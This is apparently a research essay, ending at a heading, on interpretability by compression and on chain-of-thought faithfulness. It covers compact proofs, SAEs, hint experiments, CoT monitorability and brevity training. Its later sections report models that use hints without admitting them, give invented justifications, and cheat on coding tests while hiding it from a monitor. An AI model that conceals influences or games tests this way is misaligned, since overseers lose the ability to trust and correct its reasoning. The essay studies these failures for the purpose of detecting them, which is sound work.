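total bits = bits to state the rule + bits to correct its errors

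We can write rules with seven symbols (a, b, c, d, "and", "or" and "not") at 3 bits each. If each operator comes before the things it joins, we need no brackets. The rule "a" then takes one symbol and "a, or b and c" takes five. An exact rule takes twelve: "b and c, or a together with b, c or the absence of d". If a rule is wrong in a share p of cases, an efficient code for the corrections needs on average

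p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits per case

When all sixteen inputs are equally common, the description "a" is wrong for three of them, and correcting it takes 0.70 bits per input. The longer description "a, or b and c" is wrong for one, and correcting it takes 0.34 bits per input.

| Rule | Bits to state it | Total for 20 answers | Total for 50 | Total for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
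| a | 3 | 17 | 38 | 142 |
| a, or b and c | 15 | 22 | 32 | 82 |
| Exact rule | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The shortest rule is the best choice for 20 answers, but for 200 answers its total length is about four times that of the exact rule, so exceptions are worth stating once they come up often enough.

This also means that description length gives little weight to rare cases, however important they are. Suppose a and d occur together with nothing else in only one of 10,000 cases. Correcting "a, or b and c" over 10,000 answers then takes about 15 bits, while the exact rule is 21 bits longer. The total description is therefore shorter without the inhibitor, even if a mistake in that one case would be dangerous.

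A rule can also reproduce every answer without explaining how the model arrives at it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) addresses this with a method called surprise accounting. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies it to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. "Always TRUE" describes the outputs perfectly but doesn't explain why the circuit produces them. ARC judges an explanation by adding up the coincidences it relies on and the surprise that remains in the outputs once we know it.

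| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half, and an OR of two opposites is always TRUE. It is 23 times as long as the one-bit explanation, but its total is much lower. The fifteen extra bits of detail in the third row brought almost no benefit until the last seven were added, so someone who added detail only while the total was clearly falling would have stopped too early.

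### Which dictionary takes the fewest bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used description length to choose between sparse autoencoders. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one whose active latents take the fewest bits to send. If the dictionary has D latents and the strength of each active one takes B bits, a token costs at most about

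L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

The logarithm measures the information needed to specify which latents are active. L0 does not include this information, which matters because an SAE with fewer active latents usually needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula with GPT-2, using 7 bits for each strength. Sending the 768 raw numbers for a token takes 5,376 bits. A public SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 takes 1,405 bits. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that exactly one is active at a time. By their formula, this takes about 2,006 bits. (They print 13,993, apparently because they multiplied two terms that the formula adds.) The comparison favors the SAE because it only approximates the activity, while the other two methods reproduce it exactly, as they acknowledge.

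They then trained SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Narrower dictionaries had more active latents, which looked like dots or small fragments. The widest dictionaries had the fewest active latents, which looked like whole digits copied from the data, but the extra bits needed to specify each latent among so many outweighed the bits saved by using fewer. The researchers judged the latents by looking at them and did not test whether other people understood the strokes better.

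Minimising description length can also keep an SAE from splitting concepts unnecessarily. Suppose concepts A and B each occur in a quarter of tokens, independently. With one latent for each, L0 is 0.5, and specifying which latents are active takes 1.62 bits per token. With separate latents for "only A", "only B" and "both", L0 falls to 0.44 but the description length rises to 1.73 bits. Minimising L0 would always select the three latents, whereas minimising description length would select a latent for "both" only when A and B occur together often enough, which seems a better reason to treat the pair as a concept.

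However, the method does not count the bits needed to describe what the SAE misses, as long as the error stays within a tolerance fixed in advance. It also does not count the decoder, which the sender transmits only once. For the GPT-2 SAE, the decoder's directions contain 25,000 × 768 numbers. At 7 bits each, that is about 134 million bits, as many as the latents take for 96,000 tokens. This is negligible over a huge collection of text, but not when explaining one document.

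A description that is short in bits may still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person can understand each latent separately and add the meanings together.

Other researchers have applied description length to a network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), split the weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should use as few of them as possible on each input. The complete set therefore can't leave out part of the network, although the short list of components for one input still can.

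### Proving that a model finds the largest number

Proofs penalize omissions more strictly than ablations do. An ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a model with neutral or typical values, but a proof must hold even if those parts take the worst possible values.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no MLPs, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation, and its tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy.

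They first worked out how the models do the task. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position left average accuracy at 99.93%.

A proof that uses none of this has to run the model on all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter one uses the mathematical fact that if one of these models gives the right answer on certain simpler sequences, it must also give the right answer on the original. To cover 10, 50, 20, 30, for example, the proof checks sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and only one other, such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. The proof can also assume the worst order, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters. Even shorter proofs use the fact that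 the head pays little attention to numbers well below the largest, so they treat all such numbers as a group and assume the worst about them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

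The last column shows how many numbers one would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions hold. The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. This would be very hard to achieve without knowing something true about the model.

But a proof's length alone doesn't show this. The last two proofs are about equally long, yet one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. The shortest proof of all establishes only that the model's accuracy is at least 0%. Gross and colleagues also found that shorter proofs generally gave worse guarantees, because their simplifications of the model were less faithful to it.

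Comparing models made it possible to separate faithfulness from length. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, which is closer to the truth for some of the 151 models than for others. The guarantee tended to be tighter when this assumption was more accurate, even among proofs of the same length. The relationship was moderate. In the clearest case, differences in the assumption's accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

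In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross describes interpretability research as compressing explanations of large models, with proofs as a way to measure the compression. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this measure to networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Two research teams had proposed incompatible mechanisms for these networks, and the paper turned both explanations and a new one into proofs. The new explanation gave tighter accuracy guarantees from shorter proofs, and for a substantial fraction of the networks the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. For the rest, the explanation is presumably incomplete.

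### Noise, and attempts on larger models

Assuming the worst case gives a much weaker guarantee when a model contains many small effects that nobody can explain. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several of the model's weight matrices separately. The worst possible combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

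Later work has extended these proofs to parts of larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but uses one set of latents to reconstruct many layers. This avoids writing a new proof by hand for each model. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the guarantees were informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from several latents affecting the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to let one latent dominate each neuron helped. In one layer, keeping only the dominant latent for each neuron then preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% in an ordinary crosscoder. Training harder for this dominance made the reconstruction worse.

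Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, sought a guarantee about the SAE rather than about the model's accuracy. They calculated the largest possible gap between GPT-2's activity and an SAE's reconstruction, over a region that covers the effects of replacing words in a sentence with synonyms. Retraining the SAE for one layer to make this gap small reduced the guaranteed gap by about 90% and the average number of active latents by 81%, to 13.9. The SAE became both more concise and provably closer to the model's activity.

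This does not make the retrained latents more reliable. Of the 20 strongest latents for a sentence, only two or three were certain to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 is partly responsible, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. A reconstruction with few latents can also be accurate because the latents mix several concepts, as happens when L0 is too low. The method also checks only one layer at a time, because current verification programs can't handle the full model.

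ARC considers guarantees unworkable for large networks and proposes estimates that assume the unexplained parts have no hidden pattern. We reason the same way when we guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though nobody has proved it. For the models that find the largest number, such an estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were. But an unnoticed inhibitor could make the estimate wrong without any warning, whereas a proof would already account for it.

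Even with this more lenient standard, complete explanations exist only for tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, describes networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters, handles two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000. ARC's explanation of its accuracy takes about 40 bits, including 22 for noticing that two pairs of coefficients are almost equal. ARC thinks it more or less understands a version with 32 parameters, but after substantial effort it still does not fully understand one with 432. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that, for much wider networks, calculating the average output from the weights was more efficient than running the network on random inputs. But those networks were untrained, so they contained no learned mechanism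 to explain.

### What makes no difference, and to which question

Description length and proofs give a measurable version of Michael Strevens's argument that explanations should keep only what makes a difference. Strevens starts with causal facts that guarantee the outcome and removes every fact that the guarantee does not need. On his view, the extra facts make an explanation worse even if they are true. For example, the models that find the largest number use position terms in their computation, but an explanation of why the models are so accurate can omit those terms.

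In the four-input model with every input present, this procedure can end with "a and b", "a and c" or "b and c". It can't end with "a" alone, because a doesn't guarantee a yes when d is present and b and c are absent. None of the three explanations includes d, which is right if the question is why the answer was yes. But whether the answer would still be yes without b and c depends on d.

The bit counts show the same dependence. If a and d never occur alone, "a, or b and c" makes no errors, so it needs only 15 bits, compared with 36 for the exact rule, however many answers there are. If they do occur alone, the exact rule needs fewer bits in total once there are enough answers.

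A change of question can easily make an omitted detail relevant, as it does for the models that find the largest number. Their copying step favours the right number only when that number is about 7 or more. All four numbers are smaller than that in only about 0.01% of sequences, so "it attends to the largest number and copies it" is a good explanation of the models' average accuracy. But someone who used a model only on numbers from 0 to 6 would be relying on the explanation where it is doubtful.

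Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out a broader list of what makes an explanation of a neural network good, drawing on four accounts from the philosophy of science. Besides simplicity, they give most weight to two properties. An explanation is fruitful if it predicts data that were not available when someone proposed it. It is hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, if one can't easily adjust it to fit contrary evidence. They define a hard-to-vary explanation as one where no small edit increases

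log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

With logarithms to base 2 and complexity measured in bits, this is the negative of the two-part description length. An explanation is then hard to vary if no small cut or addition would shorten the total. They consider compact proofs promising because the method scores accuracy and simplicity together, but they note that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

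Ayonrinde and Jaburi present these properties as signs that an explanation is true. That may hold when choosing between rival mechanisms, but it doesn't fit their own example of a full record of every calculation the network performs on an input. They consider this record accurate but not a good explanation, mainly because it compresses nothing. Since the record is true, its length can't be evidence that it is false. Its flaw is that it isn't useful to a person, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers with different purposes may value different properties.

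ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's behaviour. If an explanation only has to give the network's average output, it can consist of that one number, which is as concise and accurate as possible but reveals nothing about the mechanism. ARC therefore requires accurate estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network. Because ARC measures the average error, an explanation can pass and still be badly wrong about a rare question that matters to a particular user.

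## Reasoning text that varies in length without being trained to

A chain of thought is easier for people to read than an explanation that only an algorithm can use, and its length varies widely even when nobody has trained the model to be brief. The same model may write a few hundred tokens on one question and several thousand on another, and many models have a setting for reasoning effort. If longer reasoning shows more of the computation, it should also reveal more about what influenced the answer. The results of two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether it does.

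### Hints that models use without admitting it

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. The hint might be a Stanford professor's opinion, or an answer the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint. After correcting for switches that would have happened by chance, they found that Claude's chain of thought did so 25% of the time on average and R1's did so 39% of the time.

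The experimenters call a chain of thought faithful if the model acknowledges the hint in it. This tests for only one cause of the answer, but the experimenters know about that cause and the model could mention it in a few words.

Chains of thought were longer when they left out the hint than when they acknowledged it. Claude's averaged about 2,060 tokens without the acknowledgment and 1,440 with it, and R1's averaged about 6,000 and 4,740. A possible reason is that a chain of thought that openly accepts the hint can end there, while one that doesn't has to give other grounds for the hinted option. If so, the extra text justifies the answer rather than recording more fully how the model reached it.

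### Longer reasoning that is easier to monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. The paper used all three kinds of monitorability test. Intervention tests change the input, process tests use problems with few solution paths, and outcome-property tests concern a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

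They score the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of affected responses that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of unaffected responses that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. A monitor that gets 80% of each group right scores 0.64.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell whether the hint caused any particular answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues give the full calculation. Suppose a model chooses option C in 20% of attempts without a hint and in 60% when a hint points to C. The hint then caused at least (60 − 20)/60, or two thirds, of the C answers given with the hint. If the monitor flags half of all the C answers given with the hint, its true positive rate is 0.50/0.67 = 0.75.

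The true negative rate is the square root of the product of two rates, one for responses to the question without the hint and one for responses where the model saw the hint but chose another option. If the monitor correctly leaves 90% of each group unflagged, the true negative rate is 0.90 and the score is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.68. The adjustment is somewhat generous, because a monitor that flags two thirds of the C answers gets a perfect true positive rate even if the hint did not cause some of the answers it flagged.

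Guan, Wang and colleagues also found that a smaller model reasoning at high effort could match the ability of a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. However, this takes more computing power overall.

### How both results can hold

Chen, Benton and colleagues compared the lengths of responses that mentioned using the hint with the lengths of those that didn't. The two groups could contain different questions, and models tend to reason for longer on hard ones. Changing a model's effort setting, by contrast, varies the length of its reasoning on the same questions. The hypothetical figures below show how longer reasoning could mention using hints more often on each kind of question but less often overall.

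| Responses that admit the hint | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Hard questions | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All questions | 52 of 100 (52%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Long reasoning has an admission rate ten percentage points higher than short reasoning in each of the first two rows, but 14 points lower in the last. The last row reverses because most of the long responses are to hard questions, where admissions are rarer. Something similar may have happened in the hint experiments, since admissions were also rarer for both models on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, than on the easier exam questions in MMLU.

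Comparing models can give a different result from comparing responses within one model. R1 wrote about three times as much as Claude and admitted hints more often, although each model admitted them less often in its longer responses. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and other pairs show the opposite. Of two models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues had trained to be brief, the one that wrote more had a lower g-mean² on medical questions with misleading cues (0.49 against 0.83).

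A better test of whether length itself matters is to make a model write more without rewarding it for being informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, using a small coding model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it. Before retraining, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. The researchers retrained one copy to write reasoning that carries more information about its output, and another simply to write more. Average length was almost the same, at 233 tokens for the first copy and 237 for the second. The monitor caught 37.4% of the first copy's cheating and 3.9% of the second's, so extra length alone helped it only slightly.

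The two studies from 2025 also measured different things. A model's reasoning may never state that the model used a hint, but still allow a monitor to work this out. Chen, Benton and colleagues would count this as a failure, while Guan, Wang and colleagues would count it as a success.

### Clues that take work to use

If a prompt includes a professor's opinion on the answer to a multiple-choice question, a model can use it without mentioning it, because copying the suggested letter takes no reasoning. The model may still write thousands of tokens about the question itself. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that the chain of thought should be more revealing when the model needs it to work something out. METR thinks models are likely to need it for many dangerous kinds of reasoning, such as planning sabotage.

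To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note in a software log that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR paired the clues with maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so the model was very unlikely to guess them. If it got one right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

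METR calls a chain of thought strictly faithful if it acknowledges the clue, and faithful in a relaxed sense if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in working it out. In METR's illustration, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The chain of thought gives a false source for the calculation, but a reader can still follow the steps.

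The models were not reliably faithful by the strict standard, even on complex clues, but they were nearly always faithful by the relaxed standard when they needed written reasoning to use the clue. METR found only three plausible failures among 21,272 such responses, and those three may have been mislabeled.

METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether the first model had used a clue. METR gave it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue or the rest of the prompt. It detected 99.3% of the responses that used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial. A chain of thought can therefore reveal a decisive influence that it doesn't mention, perhaps because the reasoning fails to solve the problem but still ends with the right answer.

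These results come from favourable conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make models rely on them. That prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more. The judge wrongly flagged 3.8% of the responses that did not use a clue. If only one response in 1,000 used a clue, the judge would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case.

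### More reasoning, but not better predictions

Monitors look for a particular influence, but a reader may want to predict what the model will do on other inputs. Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations helped more with such predictions when the model had reasoned for longer first. They scored an explanation +1 if it corrected an observer's prediction, −1 if it made a correct prediction wrong, and 0 if it changed nothing. They correlated these scores with the number of reasoning tokens for eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

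All eight correlations between reasoning length and the scores were negative but weak, ranging from −0.018 to −0.061, so length accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in the scores in every case. Mayne and colleagues warn that hard questions might both lengthen the reasoning and make the model's behaviour harder to predict, so the correlations are not evidence that longer reasoning does harm. When they varied the effort setting instead, explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were slightly more useful at the highest setting than with no reasoning, while those from GPT-5.2 showed no clear trend.

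The clearest advantage for a shorter text came when Mayne and colleagues compared two texts by the same model. For the Qwen 3 family, they gave observers either the full chain of thought, averaging 722 words, or the explanation the model wrote for its user, averaging 135. The explanations consistently gave a higher normalized simulatability gain. Their length may be only part of the reason, perhaps because the prompt asked for the important factors in the explanation, whereas a chain of thought is written to solve a problem and also contains calculations, doubts and abandoned ideas.

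A high gain also doesn't prove that an explanation describes the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. For the leading GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, so another model's explanation was almost as useful as the model's own.

Much of the benefit seems to come from helping observers recognize when an answer will stay the same. One observer, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of such cases without an explanation and 18.2% with one. Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied three reasoning models that they had not yet trained to be brief. When these models' answers did change, reading the chain of thought made observers 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate.

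In one of their examples, the model Olmo3-7B had to predict whether a patient had diabetes. Its long chain of thought mentioned her low genetic risk but dismissed it and gave her blood glucose as the main factor, and the model answered no. When only her genetic risk was changed, to medium, the model answered yes. All three observers who had read the reasoning predicted that this second answer would be no, while those who had seen only the question and the first answer all predicted yes. The reasoning mentioned the factor that changed the answer, but misled observers by dismissing it.

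### What the visible answer leaves out

Most users read a model's answer but not its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how much they miss. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six types of misleading hint, and kept the 10,506 responses in which the model chose the hinted option over the right one. A response counted as acknowledging the hint if it contained one of a few keywords, such as "professor" or "expert" for a hint from a professor.

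| Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would miss the hint in more than half of these cases, even though the reasoning mentioned it. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also varied by hint, from 38.7% when models deferred to a professor, which they often did openly, to 62.7% when they used information they were not supposed to have.

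Many of the least open answers were a single letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that option A was right, decided to follow an answer key that said C, and answered only "C". Such an answer omits all of the reasoning, but a longer one can be worse because it can give false reasons. On a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1 recognised in its reasoning that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B. It then gave the hinted option D, arguing that diluted urine leaves fewer mineral deposits on a catheter. This argument would probably persuade more readers than a bare letter, but it appeared nowhere in the model's reasoning and was not how the model had arrived at D.

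These omissions were not related to how long the model had reasoned. The median chain of thought had 4,832 tokens when both texts acknowledged the hint, 4,276 when only the reasoning did, and 4,348 when neither did. Young's result differs from those of the earlier hint experiments, where reasoning that failed to admit the hint was clearly longer. They are hard to compare directly, because a keyword can appear in reasoning that never admits relying on the hint.

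### Scores that favour long or short texts

Keyword matching also favours long texts. Young's keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in 4,000 tokens of reasoning but not in a one-letter answer. Length could therefore explain some of the gap between reasoning and answers. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Young also read more than 60 of the responses and found many where the reasoning discussed the hint explicitly and the answer did not. About 6.5% of responses hit a length limit, which may have cut off some acknowledgments, but Young estimates that this changed the overall rates by at most about 3 percentage points.

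Other scores favour short texts. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) studies systems that search a collection of documents before answering a question. There, "faithful" means that the retrieved documents support the answer, not that an explanation matches the model's computation. A score that requires every claim to be supported favours short answers, because they make fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with one claim has a 90% chance of being fully supported, but an answer with ten has only a 35% chance. Levy and colleagues warn that faithfulness scores can also rise when answers become safer and less specific.

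The same thing would happen if someone scored a chain of thought only by checking whether its statements were true. In the four-input model, "because of a" is a single true claim, since a alone is enough for a yes when all four inputs are present. It would get a perfect score even though it leaves out the backup and the inhibitor. To compare explanations of different lengths fairly, a score has to penalize omissions as well as false statements. Normalized simulatability gain does this to some extent, because leaving out an important factor makes the model's answers harder to predict.

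### Whether hint tests still work

Hint tests depend on models doing something they shouldn't, so they could become useless as models improve. Mayne and colleagues developed their measure partly for this reason. They quote Anthropic as saying, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. Hint tests still work to some extent, since all thirty models tested in a replication published in August 2026 followed wrong hints some of the time, though newer Claude models did so less often than older ones.

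Models in the replication were also more likely to admit following a wrong hint than a right one, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. A model that follows a right hint may have partly solved the problem itself, so it has less to admit. Excluding questions that the model sometimes solved without help reduced the difference to 19 points. The admission rate therefore depends on both how many hints are right and how hard the questions are.

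The measured rate of admissions also depends on which model judges the reasoning. When two Claude models judged the same chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, the older one found far fewer admissions than the newer one. Young reports from a companion study that the choice of classifier can change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between Claude and R1 in the original experiments.

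For many recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning. When the summary doesn't mention a hint, they can't tell whether the full reasoning mentioned it.

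## Models trained to reason in fewer words

A model trained to reason briefly has less text to work with when it chooses its answer than a model whose full reasoning is summarized afterward. Developers train models this way because long reasoning is slow and expensive, but the training might lead a model to leave out the steps that a reader most needs. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by training three open models to reason more briefly, then measuring how well the shorter text predicted the models' answers and whether it still revealed what had influenced them.

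### Three ways to reward brevity

The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, all of which reason in text before answering. In training, each model made 16 attempts at each of about 2,200 problems from maths competitions, and the training made high-scoring attempts more likely in future. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three scoring rules from earlier research. If "correctness" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rules are

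fixed budget (ThinkPrune): correctness of whatever fits in the first L tokens

stated target (L1): correctness − α × |length − target|

relative length (GLP): correctness + β × (0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest))

The fixed budget L was 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 for Qwen3-8B. The stated target is a request in the prompt to think for a certain number of tokens. In the relative-length rule, "shortest" and "longest" refer to the model's attempts at the same problem. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but never gains any for being short.

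The table shows the scores of four hypothetical attempts at one problem, with a budget of 4,000, a target of 3,000, α = 0.0001 and β = 1.

| Attempt | Fixed budget | Stated target | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The fixed budget does not reward the model for shortening an attempt that already fits, and the stated target penalizes attempts that are too short or too long. The relative-length rule favours the shortest correct attempt even when all the attempts are brief, so training keeps pushing the model towards shorter answers.

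A model trained with stated targets can be asked for different lengths, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested each of these models at 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. The other two rules add one setting each, for a total of five settings per base model and 15 in all.

Much of the original reasoning was unnecessary for solving maths problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote about 5,500 tokens per problem on a standard test and solved 89%. The fixed budget cut this to about 1,060 tokens and raised accuracy to 93%, while the relative-length rule cut it to about 890 tokens with 90% accuracy. With a target of 512 tokens, accuracy fell to 69%.

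### Predicting the model's answers from shorter reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by NSG, the share of an observer's prediction errors that the reasoning removes. They used the same seven tasks as Mayne and colleagues, with three other models as observers. NSG was significantly lower after training in 11 of the 15 settings. Each cell in the table gives NSG, then consistency, which is how often the model gave its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

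| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.8%; 90.9% | 32.7%; 89.1% | 38.4%; 91.9% |
| Fixed budget | 29.6%; 91.3% | 29.0%; 87.9% | 38.5%; 91.5% |
| Relative length | 33.1%; 90.9% | 23.0%; 84.9% | 29.7%; 88.8% |
| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6%; 89.4% | 24.6%; 88.0% | 21.5%; 84.7% |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4%; 89.3% | 24.3%; 87.1% | 21.3%; 84.4% |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3%; 87.8% | 26.4%; 86.2% | 20.3%; 83.2% |

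NSG fell most in Olmo3-7B, where training with stated targets roughly halved it and shortened the reasoning by around 70%. But the relative-length rule shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its NSG from 29.8% to 33.1%, so observers learned at least as much about that model's answers from about a third of the original text. The same rule shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 75% and lowered its NSG by almost ten points, which shows that a method that works on one model can fail on a closely related one.

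The bottom three rows describe the same trained model at different requested lengths. If NSG fell because the model had too few tokens, a larger target should have restored some of it. NSG did recover slightly for Qwen3-4B, but for the other two models it was lowest at 3,000 tokens.

### One question, several answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the loss to inconsistent answers. Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

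Predicting diabetes from a patient's record is one example. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose blood glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. Its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor, and the NSG was 76.7%. After training with stated length targets, and when given a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. The reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but the answers no longer followed it reliably, and the NSG fell to 11.8%.

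Inconsistent answers lower the maximum NSG that any explanation could reach, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated how much of each loss came from this lower maximum. Before training, Qwen3-4B's NSG was 32.7%, about half of its 64.0% maximum. Training with the relative-length rule lowered the maximum to 49.2%. If NSG had stayed at the same fraction of the maximum, it would have fallen to about 25%. It fell to 23.0%, so inconsistency accounts for about 80% of the loss.

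By this calculation, inconsistency accounts for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings where NSG fell. It accounts for only about a quarter in Qwen3-4B with targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, so the text itself seems to have become less informative in those settings. The correlation of 0.87 also overstates the evidence, because consistency limits NSG by definition and the 15 settings come from only nine trained models.

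It is less clear why the models became inconsistent. All three stated-target models were least consistent at the largest target, so too little reasoning before each answer does not seem to be the cause. The training itself may have disturbed how they make decisions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same maths problems without a length rule, so the cause could be the extra training rather than the pressure to be brief. But the training does not always reduce consistency, since Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B stayed about as consistent as before under the fixed budget. On some tasks, consistency improved. When Qwen3-4B predicted whether customers would respond to a bank's marketing, stated-target training raised its consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and its NSG by around 20 points.

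Whether an inconsistent model's reasoning is unfaithful depends on what we want it to explain. A chain of thought that cites high glucose may correctly describe why the model answered yes on that attempt, even if it would have answered no on another. But it would mislead a doctor who wants to know how the model generally answers for prediabetic patients. And if the same glucose level can lead to both answers, something besides glucose must also have affected this one.

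Shorter reasoning was a worse guide than the original when a change to the input changed the answer. The original reasoning already made observers slightly less accurate in these cases, and training lowered their accuracy by a further 3 to 8 percentage points in 10 of the 15 settings. These are often the cases people most want explained, because they show what the answer depends on.

### Influences that the shorter text still reveals

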